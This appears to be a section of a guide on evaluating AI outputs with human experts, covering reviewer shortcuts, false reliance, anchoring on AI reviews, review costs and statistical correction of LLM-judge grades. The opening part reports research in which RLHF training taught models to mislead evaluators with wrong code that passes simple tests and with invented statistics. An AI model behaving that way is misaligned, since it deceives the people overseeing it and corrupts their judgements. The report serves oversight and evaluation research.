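Reviewers with little time tend to rely on shortcuts, such as how convincing an answer sounds. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can make models better at exploiting these shortcuts. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce more of what people approve of, usually with an automated stand-in for their approval. In the study's programming task, the stand-in rewarded any solution that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple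 tests of their own.

Ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge each program. In a second task, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage of several thousand words. None of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Questions, with a reward designed for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
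| Questions, with a general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |

After training, approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the model got no better at writing correct ones. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds compared with 540), so they had not become careless. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. Before training, wrong programs had typically failed the first test. In the reading task, the trained model supported one answer with invented statistics, and an evaluator gave those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

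A later re-examination, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the training. The code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model was never given the passages. Training under these conditions can make a model's answers more convincing but not more accurate. After the critics fixed both faults in one of the two question-answering set-ups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

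Wen and colleagues reply, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, that such cuts are common in practice and that real evaluators can't read long sources either. The study's code also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if that explained most of the effect on programs. The critics did not repeat the human part of the study.

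The dispute is therefore about how often ordinary training produces misleading models. The results still show that evaluators can miss a wrong program when they have only ten minutes and run a few simple tests.

### False reliance among physicians

Experts can also be too ready to follow wrong advice from an AI system, which is called false reliance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured this with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with help from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and textbooks before it answers. CORA showed its answer and the passages it cited. The physicians marked whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own answers.

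Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across the 736 decisions, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. When CORA disagreed with them, their response depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported its answer.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
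| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

A passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof even if it lacks the fact that answers the question. The physicians saw only excerpts, without source names, and the researchers had told them not to look anything up.

The second row covers only 48 decisions, so its percentages are rough. The researchers also did not vary the citations at random, and a physician who was already wavering may have been more likely to see support in them. Some changes may also have been second thoughts, since by the study's counts CORA had agreed with the physician's correct first choice in six of the 23 lost answers.

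A reviewer who sees an LLM judge's verdict with citations is in much the same position as these physicians, even though the physicians were answering questions rather than grading a model.

### Anchoring on an AI review

Anchoring means staying too close to a judgement one has already seen. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) studied it with 29 developers, who wrote 72 reviews of small programs with planted faults. The researchers asked each developer to write one review without help, one starting from a review by ChatGPT, and one starting from a review that listed every planted fault and was presented as automated.

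The developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised, and looked mainly at the places it pointed to. They found a greater number of minor faults this way than they did without help, but not a greater number of serious ones. Neither kind of review saved time, because the developers had to check each comment against the code.

OpenAI had more success with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an AI critic missed it at least once in three attempts. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Raters preferred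 CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with errors that ChatGPT had made itself.

CriticGPT also raised many more false alarms and trivial complaints than people did. Reviewers who started from its critique wrote more complete reviews than they did alone, and raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT. But their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They often deleted its comments or kept them unchanged, and less often added new ones. The developers did much the same when they started from ChatGPT's reviews.

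OpenAI's later reviewing tool can search the whole project and run the code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that they accepted some missed faults in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a noisy tool. They weigh the value of a comment like this:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

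Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. The comment is worth showing if it has more than a 23% chance of being right (15/65). This calculation leaves out the harm from anchoring, when a comment leads the reviewer to stop looking for faults elsewhere.

Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the review tool's comments, which suggests that many comments were useful but doesn't show how many faults the tool missed. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

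### Do reviewers go easier on agents' code?

*More Code, Less Reuse* by Huang, Chen and colleagues (January 2026) used a program to classify the emotions in review comments on a set of 3,858 Python pull requests. Comments on agents' changes were more often neutral, joyful or sad than comments on people's changes, which were more often angry, disgusted, fearful or surprised. The study did not measure approval or confidence, but GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* cites it for the claim that reviewers "actually feel better about approving" code by agents.

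Reviewers may see little point in getting angry with software. The classifier was also trained on general English, and Huang and colleagues warn that it may misclassify technical discussion. Other evidence does not suggest that reviewers approve agents' code without scrutiny. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review. Comments are also weak evidence of what reviewers overlooked. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which the median pull request had no comment on any line of code, whether an agent or a person had written it.

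The finding about duplicated code is more useful to reviewers. In one project, Huang and colleagues compared each new function with the existing ones and recorded the closest match in each pull request. The average similarity of these matches was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. Pull requests with more new functions have more chances of a close match, which could explain part of the gap. But a reviewer who reads only the changed lines can't see that a similar function exists elsewhere, so GitHub is right to advise searching the project for existing versions of each new function.

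Reviewers behave differently when they think a model wrote the code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed code by human programmers, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The reviewers looked at code with this label for up to 60% longer when it was complex, but did not scan it more closely. The researchers planted faults but did not measure how many the reviewers found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. This effect is another reason to hide who wrote each output.

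### Safeguards

Reviewers should record a verdict before they see any AI analysis, as OpenAI's engineers did in their audit of SWE-Bench Pro. The evaluator can then count how often the AI changed a verdict, and in which direction. Recording a verdict first doesn't prevent false reliance on its own. The physicians who used CORA had answered first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that it contradicted.

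Showing reviewers the evidence without the AI's conclusion also helps. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had crowdworkers check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini, with different kinds of help from an AI fact checker. On the 280 sentences where the fact checker was least confident, search results with selected quotations raised the raters' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This help did not lower accuracy on sentences the fact checker had got wrong, but raters who also saw its verdict with its reasoning or a confidence score did worse on those sentences than unaided raters. This may explain why citations were risky in the study of CORA, where physicians read them as support for an answer they had already seen.

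Reviewers who run the code or look up the source don't have to rely only on the output's own explanation, but a superficial check is not enough. The students in the study by Wen and colleagues could run every program, but they used simple tests and accepted many programs that were wrong. Reviewers should choose difficult inputs, such as very large or empty ones, preferably before they read the code. For medical advice, they should open the cited guideline and find the sentence that states the dose or recommendation.

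Planted errors show how much reviewers miss. Suppose an evaluator plants 40 errors and the reviewers find 30 of them, along with 45 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, then:

estimated real errors = 45 / (30/40) = 60

About 15 real errors are therefore still undetected. With only 40 planted errors, the true total could plausibly be from 52 to 75. The estimate will be too high if the planted errors are harder to find than real ones. McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were harder to spot than the bugs human raters had already caught in ChatGPT's code, although the raters had presumably caught the easier ones.

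If reviewers get AI help, the evaluator can also plant errors in it. One AI analysis might report a fault that doesn't exist, and another might approve an answer with a dangerous dose. The share of these errors that reviewers copy directly measures false reliance. Afterwards, the evaluator has to tell the reviewers which analyses were false and exclude the grades they gave with those analyses from the results.

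Requiring reviewers to give reasons takes little effort, but none of these experiments tested whether it prevents mistakes. The evaluator who trusted the invented statistics had given a reason, and the researchers could recognize the mistake from it only because they already knew the right answer. Reasons are more useful if someone else can check them, so the form should ask for the input that makes the code fail, or the passage that contradicts the advice. A reviewer who changes a grade after seeing an AI analysis should also explain why.

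The evidence on fatigue is just as thin, since none of the studies tested a limit on session length. An evaluator can set a limit by comparing reviewers' accuracy on hidden test items early and late in a session, then ending sessions before accuracy falls. Shuffling the models' outputs keeps tired reviewers from grading one model more than another.

Reviewers also need enough time for each output. GitHub's guide describes a ten-minute review of a pull request, the same time the students had for a single short program. The guide advises asking for a smaller pull request if the change touches more than five unrelated files or nobody can state its purpose in one sentence. If an output can't be split, the reviewer should record which parts they checked, so that nobody mistakes a partial review for a full one.

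### When AI help is worth the loss of independence

Reviewers who refuse all AI help also miss mistakes it would help them correct. Physicians using CORA corrected almost five wrong answers for every right answer they changed to a wrong one, and in NOHARM's physician trial, doctors left out many good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made. But the benefit shrinks as reviewers get better. CORA was right on about 80% of the questions that physicians first got wrong, and wrong on about 9% of those they first got right. Suppose a reviewer who is right 95% of the time grades 1,000 outputs with help that is as accurate as CORA was on each group of questions, and follows it as often as the physicians did. The reviewer would correct about 26 mistakes and make about 31 new ones.

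This calculation is rough, because better reviewers may resist bad advice more often. But Jain and colleagues saw something similar as their raters gained practice. The raters' unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the search results and quotations then no longer helped. Showing raters the fact checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

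AI help also makes it harder to interpret agreement between reviewers. If three clinicians read the same AI-written analysis, they may agree because they all copied its mistake. The problem is worse if the assisting model belongs to the same family as the system under evaluation, since it may share that system's errors and tends to favour its answers.

Whether and when reviewers should use AI depends on the purpose of their grades. If the grades will serve as the standard for judging models or LLM judges, reviewers should work without AI analysis, and any AI check should come after they submit their grades. If the aim is to find as many faults as possible before release, an AI critic is worth using as a second pass, with a person checking each fault it reports. A reviewer should also search the parts of the output where the critic reported nothing.

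Reviewers may not choose to reach their own verdict before seeing an AI's analysis. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company, in which developers generally preferred to get the AI's review at the start. The grading form should therefore hide the AI analysis until the reviewer has submitted a first verdict.

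## What expert review costs in time and money

Reviewers who must reach a verdict before seeing any AI analysis have to do all the reading themselves, and that reading time accounts for most of the cost of an expert evaluation. For code, the best-documented example is the check that produced SWE-bench Verified.

### The price of checking SWE-bench Verified

*SPICE* (Bhatia, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) estimates that labelling the 1,699 candidate tasks took OpenAI's developers 2,265 hours and cost about $170,000. The estimate allows 20 minutes per task, OpenAI's figure, for each of three labellers and a moderator who settled their differences. It assumes pay of $75 an hour, based on rates for senior engineers on a freelance site.

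1,699 tasks × 4 people × 20 minutes = 2,265 hours

2,265 hours × $75 = $169,900

The total is about 27 minutes for each of the three labels. OpenAI kept only 500 of the tasks, so each task in the finished benchmark took about four and a half hours of work and cost $340. The true figures may be lower, because a moderator who reads three written explanations probably needs less than 20 minutes. Without the moderators, the total would be 1,699 hours and $127,000.

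Bhatia and colleagues also labelled 840 tasks from another collection themselves. Seven software engineering researchers, all with at least three years' professional experience, spent 882 hours on the work over seven weeks. Two of them labelled each task, so each label took about 31 minutes on average. Starting on an unfamiliar project could take up to two more hours, and all seven reported burnout.

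The team still did not trust its labels, because agreement between reviewers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, never reached 0.67, its minimum for usable results. Weekly values ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for whether the issue was clear and from −0.01 to 0.39 for whether the tests were adequate. Agreement among OpenAI's developers was also low, at just over 0.2 for issues and 0.41 for tests. These values may exaggerate the disagreement if most items fell in one class. Knowing the project seemed to help, since agreement on tests was unusually high in the first week, when many tasks came from a project the team had already discussed in depth.

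The team then built SPICE, a tool that has a language model label each task three times and uses the majority label. Labeling 1,000 tasks costs $5.10 with SPICE, compared with about $100,000 with four engineers. Its overall accuracy at finding unsolvable tasks was only 67%. On 110 tasks, it matched the majority of OpenAI's developers 87.3% of the time on whether the issue was clear, but only 68.5% on whether the tests were adequate.

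Almost a third of the labels for tests are wrong. If one engineer rechecked all 1,000 tasks to find the errors, at 20 minutes each, the cost would rise from $5.10 to about $25,000. The engineer could start with tasks where the tool's three explanations conflict, because Bhatia and colleagues found that the explanations agreed much less when the label was wrong.

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) reran SPICE with newer models on tasks whose human labellers had all agreed. On average, SPICE wrongly rejected about a quarter of the clearly described tasks and about a quarter of the adequately tested ones. A new tool, ExLabel, wrongly rejected 3.3% and 15.1% respectively, for less than three cents per task. It was worse at finding inadequate tests outside Python, with F1 scores of 35% to 40%, compared with 73% to 79% for Python tasks. Its low price also depends on expert work that others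 paid for, because it learns from about 2,000 tasks that people had already labelled.

### Clinicians' time and pay

The time a clinician needs to review one answer depends mainly on how much there is to read and compare. *BanTMedQA* (2026) paid physicians in Bangladesh 5 taka per rating, about a minute's pay at their usual hourly rate. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (2025), Croxford, Gao and colleagues report that grading an AI summary of a patient's earlier visits took ten minutes on average. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, allowed each reviewer 15 minutes per case. In *ProMedical* (2026), comparing two answers against a detailed rubric took about 30 minutes. Ten minutes is a reasonable first guess for an answer of moderate length, but timing reviewers on 20 answers would give a better estimate.

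Pay varies even more than time. The physicians in *ProMedical* had at least five years' clinical experience and earned $4 per comparison, or about $8 an hour. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of triage advice, paid $200 an hour to physicians in the United States and $125 to those elsewhere. The Japanese physicians earned about 10,750 yen an hour. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) paid general practitioners in Rwanda $9.17 for each answer they graded on 11 criteria.

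Researchers can't always hire the cheapest panel, because reviewers have to know which drugs, guidelines and services the patients have access to. Williams and colleagues recruited reviewers from a district hospital in Rwanda because they wanted judgements typical of Rwandan frontline care.

Writing a reply can be as quick as grading one. Clinicians in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) received $50 for writing ten replies to patients' messages, a task the researchers expected to take an hour.

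### A worked budget

Suppose a hospital expects about 2% of a chatbot's answers to contain a serious error and wants to estimate the rate to within one percentage point. For 95% confidence, it needs approximately this many answers:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Estimating a rate expected to be about 2%, with a margin of error of one percentage point, requires about 750 answers. If three reviewers spend ten minutes each on every answer, the work takes 375 hours of reviewer time. Halving the margin requires four times as many answers, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin.

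If reviewers find no serious errors in n answers, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 answers, that limit is about 1%, and a single error among them would raise it to about 1.6%.

| Aim | Answers | Reviewer hours | Cost at $125 an hour | Cost at $200 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out a rate above 1%, if no errors appear | 300 | 150 | $19,000 | $30,000 |
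| Estimate a 2% rate to within one point | 750 | 375 | $47,000 | $75,000 |
| Estimate a 2% rate to within half a point | 3,000 | 1,500 | $188,000 | $300,000 |
| Have an 80% chance of telling a model with a 2% rate from one with a 1% rate | 4,600 | 2,300 | $288,000 | $460,000 |

Expert review takes too long to rule out very rare errors. To rule out an error rate above 1 in 10,000, experts would have to review 30,000 answers and find no errors. At half an hour per answer, that would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one person.

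The margin of error covers only chance differences between samples, not reviewers' mistakes. If the true error rate were 2%, a majority of three reviewers like those in the section on disagreement would flag about 7% of the answers, and grading more answers would not correct this. A senior clinician could remove most of the false alarms by rechecking the 54 or so flagged answers, which would take about nine hours.

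Sending the third reviewer only the answers that the first two disagree about would cut the work from 375 hours to about 280. None of these figures includes recruiting and training the reviewers.

### Why the cost recurs

A unit test can grade every later model for the cost of running it, but clinicians have to review each new model's answers because those answers will differ from the old ones. The same model may also answer the same question differently on another day, so Williams and colleagues argue that evaluation has to continue after launch. Repeating the 375-hour review for four model updates would take 1,500 hours a year.

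Experts' work can be reused if they write down the standard instead of grading each output. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, had 20 clinicians write rubrics for an AI system that updates patients' records from recorded consultations. The clinicians spent 919 hours, or 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric, which is about $29.50 per rubric at $100 an hour. An LLM judge then used the rubrics to grade seven versions of the system, which each wrote ten notes per case for 823 cases. Reading all 57,610 notes at ten minutes each would have taken one clinician about 9,600 hours. Canvas Medical, which makes the system, funded the rubrics.

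Rubrics become less useful over time, though. The median score rose from 84% to about 95% over the seven versions, which left little room to show further improvement. New guidelines can also make a criterion wrong.

Tests also take engineers' time to maintain. In OpenAI's 2026 audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, at least six engineers reviewed each task. If each review took 20 minutes, the audit would have taken at least 276 hours.

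### Reviewers already have more code than they can read

Evaluations that recruit programmers compete for their time with ordinary review work, which is growing. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on reviews. Among respondents who were already working before AI-assisted coding, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%.

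Only 9% of the people invited took part, and those with strong feelings about reviewing may have been more likely to reply. Still, the result fits older data that *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites from Faros AI, a software analytics company. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and review time rose by 91%. That time may include waiting, so it doesn't show how many more hours reviewers worked.

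Using AI has not solved the problem of keeping up with code reviews. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 82% of respondents had used AI for reviews, and most thought it made their reviews faster and better. But those who had used it had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who hadn't, possibly because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI.

More accurate AI output does not necessarily reduce review time. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) gives the example of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, which stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026 because plausible but unfounded AI-generated reports were taking up too much time. By October, according to curl's maintainer Daniel Stenberg, most of the invented reports had disappeared, but accurate ones kept arriving in large numbers and often ran to hundreds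 of lines. Baltes and colleagues point out that total review time grows with the number of contributions as long as a person has to check any part of each one.

Projects are responding by asking more of contributors. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a count that found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 of the most popular projects on GitHub, and 74% of those policies required human involvement. The 239 practitioners in its own survey were more willing to review AI-written changes that were limited in scope, came with a reason and evidence of testing, and had a person who would answer for them. An evaluator can do most of this preparation before sending changes to maintainers. At 20 minutes each, reading 300 changes would still take 100 hours, as much time as the median developer in the survey spends on all reviews in 10 to 17 weeks.

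### What tools can make cheaper

| Part of the work | What reduces the cost | What still needs an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a project | Grouping tasks by project, or hiring its maintainers | Knowing what the project needs from a change |
| Rejecting code that does not work | Running tests first | Checking the tests and a sample of the failures |
| Finding flawed benchmark tasks | Automated labels, for a few cents per task | Labels for the tool to learn from, and a check of its results |
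| Scoring a medical answer on fixed criteria | An LLM judge, for about 5 to 12 cents per answer | Setting the criteria and checking the judge |
| Deciding what a good answer must contain | A draft by a language model | Deciding whether the draft is right |
| Judging whether an omission could harm a patient | Quick access to the relevant guideline | The judgement itself |

The cheaper methods in the table do not always produce grades equivalent to an expert's. The best LLM judge in the Rwandan study cost about 12 cents per answer but matched the clinicians on only four of the 11 criteria. Shah and colleagues had a language model write rubrics for about two cents each. On notes from the last three versions of the system, rankings based on the model's rubrics agreed with those based on a clinician's about as well as two clinicians' agreed with each other. But by then most notes scored so highly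 that the clinicians' rankings had become less consistent. The rubrics also checked only whether a note matched the consultation, which is easier than deciding what the patient needs.

Tools help less when the reviewer lacks background knowledge. The researchers who labelled tasks for Bhatia and colleagues had a language model's written guide to each project, but they still struggled with unfamiliar projects. They concluded that large-scale labelling was impractical without developers who actively work on the projects.

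Higher pay can draw experts away from other work, but it cannot quickly produce more of them. Clinicians also have to fit this work around seeing patients. The 20 who wrote rubrics for Shah and colleagues worked a total of 919 hours over five months, or about two hours a week each. At that pace, six clinicians would need about seven months for the 375-hour review, and the developer might have replaced the model by then. To finish sooner, the evaluator has to recruit more clinicians or have them read fewer answers.

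## Using a small expert sample to check and correct automated grading

If experts can read only a few hundred answers, an LLM judge can grade every answer while the experts grade a random sample. The evaluator can then use the sample to estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct its overall score.

### Testing the judge

The evaluator first settles the LLM judge's model version, prompt and rubric. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier research on software that LLM judges can match human preferences on average, but that their decisions depend on the choice of model, the format of the task and the prompt. The evaluator then draws a random sample of the outputs the judge will grade, and at least two experts grade each one without seeing the judge's verdict. An evaluator who adjusts the prompt after seeing the results needs a second sample for the final test, because the judge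 will agree with the experts more on the first sample than on other outputs.

Percent agreement can make a useless automated judge look good. For *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025), engineers tested a judge by labelling 244 patches from an AI agent, accepting 57 and rejecting 187. A judge that rejected every patch would have matched their labels 77% of the time, with a kappa of zero. Reporting false passes and false fails separately therefore helps.

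The evaluator also needs to know how well an expert would do on the same test. Philipp and colleagues held out each of their ten physicians in turn and compared that physician's grades with the majority of the other nine. The average kappa was 0.709. The best of their nine automated judges, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the majority of all ten. The average kappa between pairs of physicians, 0.612, is too low a standard for a judge because matching a majority is easier than matching a single physician.

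A judge can do well on average and still favour some models. Besides favouring their own answers, the judges usually favoured answers from other models in their family, by 4 to 12 percentage points in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, the judge was six points harsher than judges from other families, so the direction of the bias is hard to predict. Philipp and colleagues recommend choosing a judge from outside the families being evaluated where possible. Adding more judges did not help much. The best combination of five had a kappa only 0.001 higher than Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though the researchers picked it after trying many combinations on the same 200 questions.

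### Why published agreement figures are not comparable

In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) had a jury of three language models score clinical notes and answers to patients. The jury's intraclass correlation with clinicians was 0.47, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. According to the version in Nature Medicine, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), 20 clinicians rated 56 outputs for this test. With so few outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the jury's correlation runs from 0.10 to 0.69. The jury agreed with clinicians less than clinicians agreed with each other on the 31 notes (0.31 compared with 0.46), but more on the 25 answers (0.63 compared with 0.52).

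When clinicians agree this little, a simple program can easily outperform them. BERTScore, which only measures how close a text is in meaning to a reference answer, reached 0.44.

*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PhysAssistBench, which tests whether models can help a physician by searching records and questioning a simulated patient. GPT-5.4 mini grades the answers on narrow criteria, such as whether a reported value is right, using a prompt that includes the correct information from the record. Its grades matched those of human annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 criteria. The eight annotators were trained and had research experience in clinical AI, but they were not physicians, and all the answers they graded came from one model, GLM-5.

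| Study | What the judge graded | Whom it had to match | Measure | Judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philipp and colleagues | Short exam answers, right or wrong | Majority of ten physicians | Kappa | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Bedi and colleagues | Notes and answers to patients, scored for quality | Clinicians | Intraclass correlation | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Du and colleagues | Narrow criteria, met or not met | Trained annotators | Percent agreement | 95% | Not reported |

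The 95% agreement is not corrected for chance. Since GLM-5 met about 70% of the criteria, kappa would be roughly 0.89. That is still the highest of the three figures, but checking a value against a record is much easier than judging whether advice is complete.

The MedHELM figure doesn't reflect differences in strictness, because Bedi and colleagues first put every rater's scores on a common scale. A jury that scored every answer one point too high would get the same correlation. In the German study, being too lenient would lower a judge's agreement. The judges in that study also had a reference answer, and each question had a single gap to fill.

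None of these figures shows how well a judge will do on another task, so evaluators have to compare the judge with experts using the outputs and criteria from their own evaluation.

### A judge for code

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, tested an automated judge on bug fixes at Google. They first measured how well human graders agreed. Three developers each wrote their own rubric for five bugs and used it to grade 52 patches, and their kappa was only 0.31. When the same developer graded the patches twice with different rubrics, the kappa between the two sets of grades was 0.35 to 0.49. Three new developers who shared one carefully written rubric for each bug reached 0.66.

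The team therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft a rubric for each bug, and developers corrected the drafts before the judge used them. They changed 44 of the 50, for example to remove requirements that only the original fix would meet. The judge then graded 115 patches, all of which had passed the test that exposed the bug.

| Patches | Kappa with the developers | Accepted patches that were valid | Valid patches accepted |
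|---|---|---|---|
| The 81 on which three developers agreed at once | 0.75 | 80% | 94% |
| All 115 | 0.57 | 65% | 93% |

The lower row is the relevant one in practice, because nobody knows beforehand which patches the developers will disagree about. More than a third of the patches the judge accepted were invalid, but it rejected few valid ones, so it is better suited to discarding bad patches than to approving good ones.

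Models judging without such rubrics have also done poorly. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) had eight models judge whether about 2,700 Java and Python functions were correct. Even the best of them, the now old GPT-4-turbo, was often wrong.

### Severe errors need a separate test

If 2% of answers are dangerous, a judge that misses all of them can still agree with experts 98% of the time. The published figures don't show how often judges miss dangerous answers. In PhysAssistBench, the judge and the annotators disagreed on 14 of 334 criteria about safety and invented facts, but Du and colleagues don't separate missed faults from false alarms. The German physicians graded dangerous answers as "incorrect", the same grade they gave other wrong answers.

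A random sample of 300 answers would contain about six dangerous ones. Even if the judge caught all six, it could plausibly miss up to 39% of dangerous answers in general, because a judge with that miss rate would still catch all six about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). To be 95% confident that the judge misses fewer than 5%, the evaluator would need it to catch 59 out of 59 dangerous answers. Finding that many at random would take about 3,000 expert grades.

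Planting errors in good answers is much cheaper, and Farrow and colleagues used this method to find that rubric scores often do not reflect a wrong dose. The test set should also include the unaltered answers, because a judge could catch every planted error by failing every answer. The judge may still do worse on errors that models make on their own, so the report should also include any severe errors that experts find in the random sample.

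### Correcting the judge's average

Most research on LLM judges tries to make them more accurate. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) instead accepts that they are biased and corrects the bias with a small set of human labels. The method, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in Science in 2023, follows from simple arithmetic. Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. For every output:

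expert's grade = judge's grade + (expert's grade − judge's grade)

The same is true of the averages over all outputs. The evaluator knows the judge's average because the judge has graded everything. The average difference is unknown, but a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of it:

estimated pass rate = judge's average on all outputs + average of (expert − judge) on the sample

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs. Experts grade a random 300 and find that the judge wrongly passed 42 of them (14%) and wrongly failed nine (3%). Each wrong pass counts as −1 and each wrong fail as +1, so the average difference is −11 percentage points:

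80% + 3% − 14% = 69%

The judge's grades help because a random sample can be unusually hard or easy. Suppose the judge passed only 77% of the 300 and the experts passed 66%, which is 11 points lower. An evaluator using only the experts' grades would report 66%. But the judge passed 80% of the full set, which suggests that the sample was harder than average. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the 11-point gap from that 80% and still gives 69%.

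Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of the estimate, which in simpler notation is:

variance = p(1 − p)/N + (d − b²)/n

Here p is the judge's pass rate, N the number of outputs with only the judge's grade, d the share of the sample on which expert and judge disagree, b the average difference, and n the number of expert grades. N is strictly 9,700 in the example, but using 10,000 makes almost no difference:

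0.80 × 0.20/10,000 + (0.17 − 0.11²)/300 = 0.000016 + 0.000526 = 0.000542

The standard error is the square root of this, or 2.3 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is ±4.6 points. The judge's grades alone would have given 80% with a margin of only ±0.8 points, but that estimate would have been wrong by 11 points.

The correction makes the judge agree with the experts on average, so it can't remove the experts' own mistakes. It also requires the 300 outputs to be chosen at random. The same method works for rubric scores, using the difference between the expert's score and the judge's.

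An older method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, instead uses the judge's pass rate among good outputs and its fail rate among bad ones. Chen and colleagues prove that it is less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples. In the example it also gives 69%, but its standard error is 3.8 points, larger than the 2.7 points from the 300 expert grades alone.

### How many expert grades a judge saves

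With n expert grades and no judge, the variance would be 0.69 × 0.31/n, which equals 0.000542 when n is 394. The judge's 10,000 grades therefore add as much information as about 94 extra expert grades.

Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the expert sample. Having the judge grade a million outputs would raise the equivalent expert sample size only from 394 to 406. How often the judge and the experts disagree matters more than how many outputs the judge grades.

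A tuned version of the method gives the judge less weight when it is less reliable. It starts from the experts' average and adds only part of the difference you get by subtracting the judge's pass rate on the sample from its pass rate on the full set. In the example, the best weight is about 0.66. With an experts' average of 66%, if the judge passed 77% of the sample and 80% of the full set, the tuned estimate would be 66 + 0.66 × 3, or about 68%.

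The table shows how useful 300 expert grades are when paired with each of three hypothetical automated judges. In each case, the true pass rate is 69% and the judge grades 10,000 outputs.

| Judge wrongly passes | Judge wrongly fails | Equivalent expert grades | With tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 1,140 | 1,230 |
| 14% | 3% | 390 | 450 |
| 14% | 10% | 260 | 360 |

With the worst judge, the basic method is less precise than ignoring the judge altogether.

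The middle judge from the example has a kappa of 0.56 with the experts, almost the same as Google's code judge on all its patches. With tuning, it saves about 150 expert grades. Those grades would cost about $3,100 at ten minutes each and $125 an hour, while having the judge grade 10,000 answers at 12 cents each would cost $1,200. A mediocre judge can therefore save more than it costs, but the evaluator still has to hire most of the experts.

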